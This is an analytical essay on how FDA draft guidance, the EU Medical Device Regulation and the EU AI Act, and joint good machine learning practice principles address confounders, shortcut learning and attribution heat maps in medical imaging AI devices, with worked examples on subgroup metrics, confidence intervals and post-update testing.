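Special controls address the risks of a particular type of device. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule cover risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. The FDA could also use special controls to require a test for a known confounder in every device of one type.

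The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what the agency wants to see, whichever regulatory route a manufacturer takes. It was still draft guidance in early October 2026, and even a final version would not be binding, so a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

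### Confounders in the FDA's draft

The draft describes shortcut learning much as the research does. Models can learn features that are unique to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients and have little to do with the disease. The FDA's examples are a dataset in which one instrument took all the images of diseased patients, and melanoma photographs that include a ruler. It also warns that a confounder is particularly hard to notice when the development and validation data share it.

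The FDA uses "validation" to mean the final test of a device, but machine learning researchers often use the word for the images on which they tune a model. The FDA asks manufacturers to avoid the second usage, because mixing the two in a submission could make tuning results look like results from an independent test.

The FDA recommends that the final test use images from hospitals that did not supply the development data, and it wants developers to have no access to those images. It considers a single hospital generally insufficient and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This partly tests claim (c), that performance holds when the confounder's link to the disease is broken. The test works if that link is absent or different at the new hospitals. But a classifier that recognises portable scanners could pass at all three sites, because clinicians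 everywhere use them for the sickest patients.

Representative data don't solve this problem either. In an April 2026 report on a talk by Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device center, MedTech Dive described training data that reflect the intended patients as a requirement for all AI algorithms. Such data would still contain the link between portable scanners and serious illness. The draft acknowledges that a model can learn spurious features from representative data.

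Analysing results by subgroup is more likely to expose such a shortcut. The FDA recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, disease characteristics, hospital, imaging equipment and any other confounding factor that may affect performance. The choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose 90 of 100 patients imaged on scanner A are sick, but only 10 of 100 on scanner B, and a classifier reports disease for every image from scanner A and none from scanner B.

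| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner A | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Scanner B | 90% | 0% | 100% |

This classifier is 90% accurate on both scanners even though it has learned nothing about the disease. Only sensitivity and specificity, calculated separately for each scanner, reveal the shortcut. The draft lists these two measures among those a manufacturer might report, so a reviewer could ask for them by scanner.

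The subgroups may also be too small for statistically conclusive results, because the FDA expects only a reasonable number of patients in each one unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. If a device detects the disease in 18 of 20 sick patients on one type of scanner, its measured sensitivity there is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the device could plausibly miss almost a third of such patients.

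The draft's advice on robustness comes closest to claim (b), that the output stays the same when only the confounder changes. The draft says manufacturers should test reasonably foreseeable changes in the input where the risk justifies it, and the FDA notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to small shifts, rotations, lighting changes and random noise. The draft does not list hospital tokens or printed labels, but a paired marker test would fit under this heading. The manufacturer would have to explain how it made the edited images and why they suit the purpose, as the draft recommends for synthetic data in general.

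### Heat maps as a display feature

The draft lists heat maps, overlays and quality indicators among the display features that a user can turn on or off. The FDA asks the manufacturer to describe these features and how they might affect the user's decisions. The labeling should also explain any visualisation that adds context to the model's output. None of these recommendations makes a heat map evidence of accuracy.

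In an appendix on transparency, the FDA says that explanations can increase a user's confidence in the output, but that a poorly designed or poorly validated explanation could "significantly mislead users". The agency therefore recommends that manufacturers validate explanations through appropriate testing. It does not specify the tests, but its warning about explanations not validated for the target users suggests testing with those users.

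A test with users can show that a heat map is useful without showing that it is faithful to the classifier. Suppose radiologists detect 80% of pneumonias unaided, 86% when they also see the classifier's score, and 90% when they see the score and a heat map. This would be good evidence that the map helps radiologists. The manufacturer still wouldn't know whether the classifier relies on a hospital token, because a map that only highlights where pneumonia usually occurs might help them just as much.

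For devices that help doctors read images, the FDA regards reader studies, which compare doctors with and without the device, as the usual main evidence of performance. But a reader study can hide a shortcut. If the doctors correct most of the classifier's mistakes during the study, the combined performance looks good, but more of those mistakes may reach patients in hospitals where doctors are busier. The agency therefore notes that some devices also need a test of the model alone.

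A manufacturer can't fully deal with a known shortcut by disclosing it, for instance with a label that warns radiologists about tokens. The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it. The agency also acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network well enough for a user to fully understand why it made a recommendation.

Under the draft, manufacturers should describe the loss function and any regularisation used in training, in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. An attribution penalty is part of the loss function, so the reviewer would learn that the developer had trained the classifier to produce clean maps, and with which attribution method. This information matters greatly for interpreting a clean map.

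### What a public summary shows

The public sees much less than the reviewer. The FDA publishes a summary for most authorised devices, and the draft includes an invented example, a 510(k) summary for software that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". A table compares the new device with its predecessor by intended use, inputs, outputs, reference diagnosis and performance, but has no row for explanations. The new device has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 83%, compared with 82% and 81% for its predecessor.

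These figures would not show whether either device used a confounder. If the sick patients in the test were more often recorded on one machine, the extra five points of sensitivity could come from recognizing that machine. The example reports the same 87% and 83% for data the developer held out from the two hospital networks used in training, and those data would share any confounder with the training data. It also describes a validation study in 25,000 patients from five health systems. A reader of a real summary would need to know which dataset produced the figures in the table.

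The validation study also excluded patients with pacemakers. That may be sensible for electrocardiograms, but such an exclusion limits what the results can show. For example, a study without these patients could not test whether a chest radiograph classifier uses pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart.

The FDA recommends that a device's summary describe the data, how the manufacturer kept test data independent of training data, and how it will update the model. The manufacturer may leave out trade secrets, which could include the details of an attribution penalty. Without those details, a reader may be unable to tell whether a heat map mentioned in the summary was optimised during training.

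### European and international rules

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation of every device and requires software to be reliable, give repeatable results and perform as intended. Most diagnostic software also needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state for this work. The Regulation does not mention attribution maps.

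The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers must examine their data for biases likely to affect health and safety, and the data must suit the setting where the system will operate. The system must also be accurate and robust. A pneumonia classifier that reads hospital tokens would plausibly breach these duties, but the Act does not prescribe a test that would detect the problem.

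The EU AI Act requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output. The instructions must describe any features that help explain that output. The people who oversee the system must also be able to interpret its output, for example by using available interpretation tools. A heat map could help a manufacturer meet these requirements, but the Act doesn't require one, and the manufacturer would still have to show separately that the system is accurate.

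The Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. In June 2025, the EU's device and AI bodies issued joint guidance that treats the two laws as complementary, and manufacturers can keep a single set of technical documents for both.

The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, accounting for shared patients, equipment and hospitals. They should also test devices under clinically relevant conditions and consider potential confounders. The seventh principle, which the FDA repeats in its draft, is to assess how the doctor and the model perform together. Users should also receive clear information, but the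 principles do not mention attribution maps.

### What an attribution check would have to show

No rule prevents a manufacturer from offering an attribution check as proof that its classifier ignores a token. The FDA's voluntary Medical Device Development Tools programme qualifies methods of evaluating devices, each only for a stated purpose. The draft's standards for testing a diagnostic device also apply fairly well to an attribution check, because the check is itself a diagnostic test that looks for a classifier's reliance on a confounder.

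The manufacturer would first have to state its claim. "The maps do not highlight the token" is claim (a), which provides little information about patients. "Adding the token changes the log-odds of disease by no more than 0.1 in adult chest radiographs" is claim (b), with a limit and a scope. To support claim (b) with maps, the manufacturer would need to show that the maps predict the size of that change.

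Validating an attribution-based check requires a reference standard, which the FDA defines as the best available representation of the truth about each case. For reliance on a token, the reference standard is a paired marker test. The validation study would run this test on many classifiers and compare its results with those from the attribution maps. For measurements of poorly defined quantities, such as those from questionnaires, the FDA also mentions a requirement for construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. This requirement fits attribution well, because attribution has no agreed definition either.

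The people who judge the maps should not know which classifiers rely on the token, and those who run the paired tests should not see the maps. The FDA recommends the same separation between a device's output and the reference diagnosis. The manufacturer should also fix the attribution method, the baseline, the threshold and the number of images before the study begins. Otherwise it could try several combinations and report only the one with the best agreement.

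The result needs a confidence interval and a goal set in advance, because the FDA does not generally accept an estimate alone in the main analysis. Suppose the goal is to catch at least 80% of classifiers that rely on the token. A check that catches 27 of 30 has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but it does not meet the goal because the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 98%. A check that catches 90 of 100 has the same estimated sensitivity and meets the goal, because its interval runs from 82% to 95%. The study also has to report the false alarm rate in the same way. No published experiment on attribution maps provides both rates for a device like the one under review.

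Inspectors may be tempted to set aside maps they can't interpret. The FDA warns about a similar problem with devices that reject low-quality images, since the rejected images may be the difficult ones. If an inspector discards 40 of 200 maps as unclear and 8 of the remaining 160 highlight the token, the reported share is 5%. If all 40 discarded maps also highlighted the token, the share would be 24%. The draft recommends reporting this kind of worst case.

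The check also has to give consistent results. The FDA distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under different ones. LIME and SmoothGrad both change the image at random, so either can produce a different map each time it runs on the same image and classifier. The check is reproducible if another inspector, using other patients' images, reaches the same verdict. Consistency is necessary but proves little by itself, since a method that always highlights the edges of a radiograph is highly consistent but doesn't show whether the classifier uses a confounder.

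Independence from development is the hardest condition for an attribution check to meet. The FDA recommends keeping test images from developers, but attribution methods are public, so a developer can train a classifier against one without seeing any test images. The validation study would therefore have to include classifiers trained with the same penalty as the device, some of which still relied on the token. If the penalty removed that reliance from all of them, the manufacturer could present the result directly. Otherwise, the study would show how often the attribution maps missed the remaining reliance.

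### Evidence after an update

Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. The FDA asks manufacturers to list any differences between that version and the one they will sell, and to assess how these might affect safety and effectiveness. One reason is to prevent developers from adjusting a model after they have seen its test results. Even a little retraining matters for an attribution check, because it can shift a network's reliance from one confounder to another without visibly changing its accuracy.

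Manufacturers often want to retrain AI devices after authorisation, and the National Law Review notes that such software may need repeated adjustment by design. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how manufacturers can get permission for future changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It does not have to include an attribution map.

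*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing submission for each one. Other modifications may still need a new submission. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

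The plan's testing procedure therefore determines whether anyone checks an update for new shortcuts. If it requires only that overall performance not fall, a retrained classifier could start to use the token and still pass. Suppose the token's average effect on the log-odds rises from 0.05 in the authorised version to 0.40 in the new one, while the AUC stays at 0.90. The update would pass a test based on the AUC but fail one that limited the token's effect to 0.1.

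A paired marker test is easy to repeat because the edited images already exist. Running a new version of the model on 300 pairs takes 600 predictions and no further work by radiologists. But developers who see the results after every update can gradually tune the model to those pairs. The manufacturer could avoid this by having someone outside the development team hold the pairs and replace some of them each time. Repeating an attribution check is just as easy, but if the update changed the attribution penalty, the evidence that validated the check may no longer apply.

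Evidence about an unchanged model can also go out of date, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its printed labels or starts sending a different mix of patients. The FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor for such changes, but whether it requires a monitoring plan depends on the route to market. It can make a plan a condition of premarket approval or, after a De Novo request, a special control. For a 510(k) device, it generally doesn't require a plan unless one is already a special control for that device type.

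Monitoring accuracy alone would be a slow way to find a new shortcut, because the hospital first has to establish which patients had the disease. A change in the images can often be detected much sooner, since image files normally record the scanner's make and model. When an unfamiliar scanner or token appears, the device's manufacturer could repeat the tests before the hospital relies on the device for those images.
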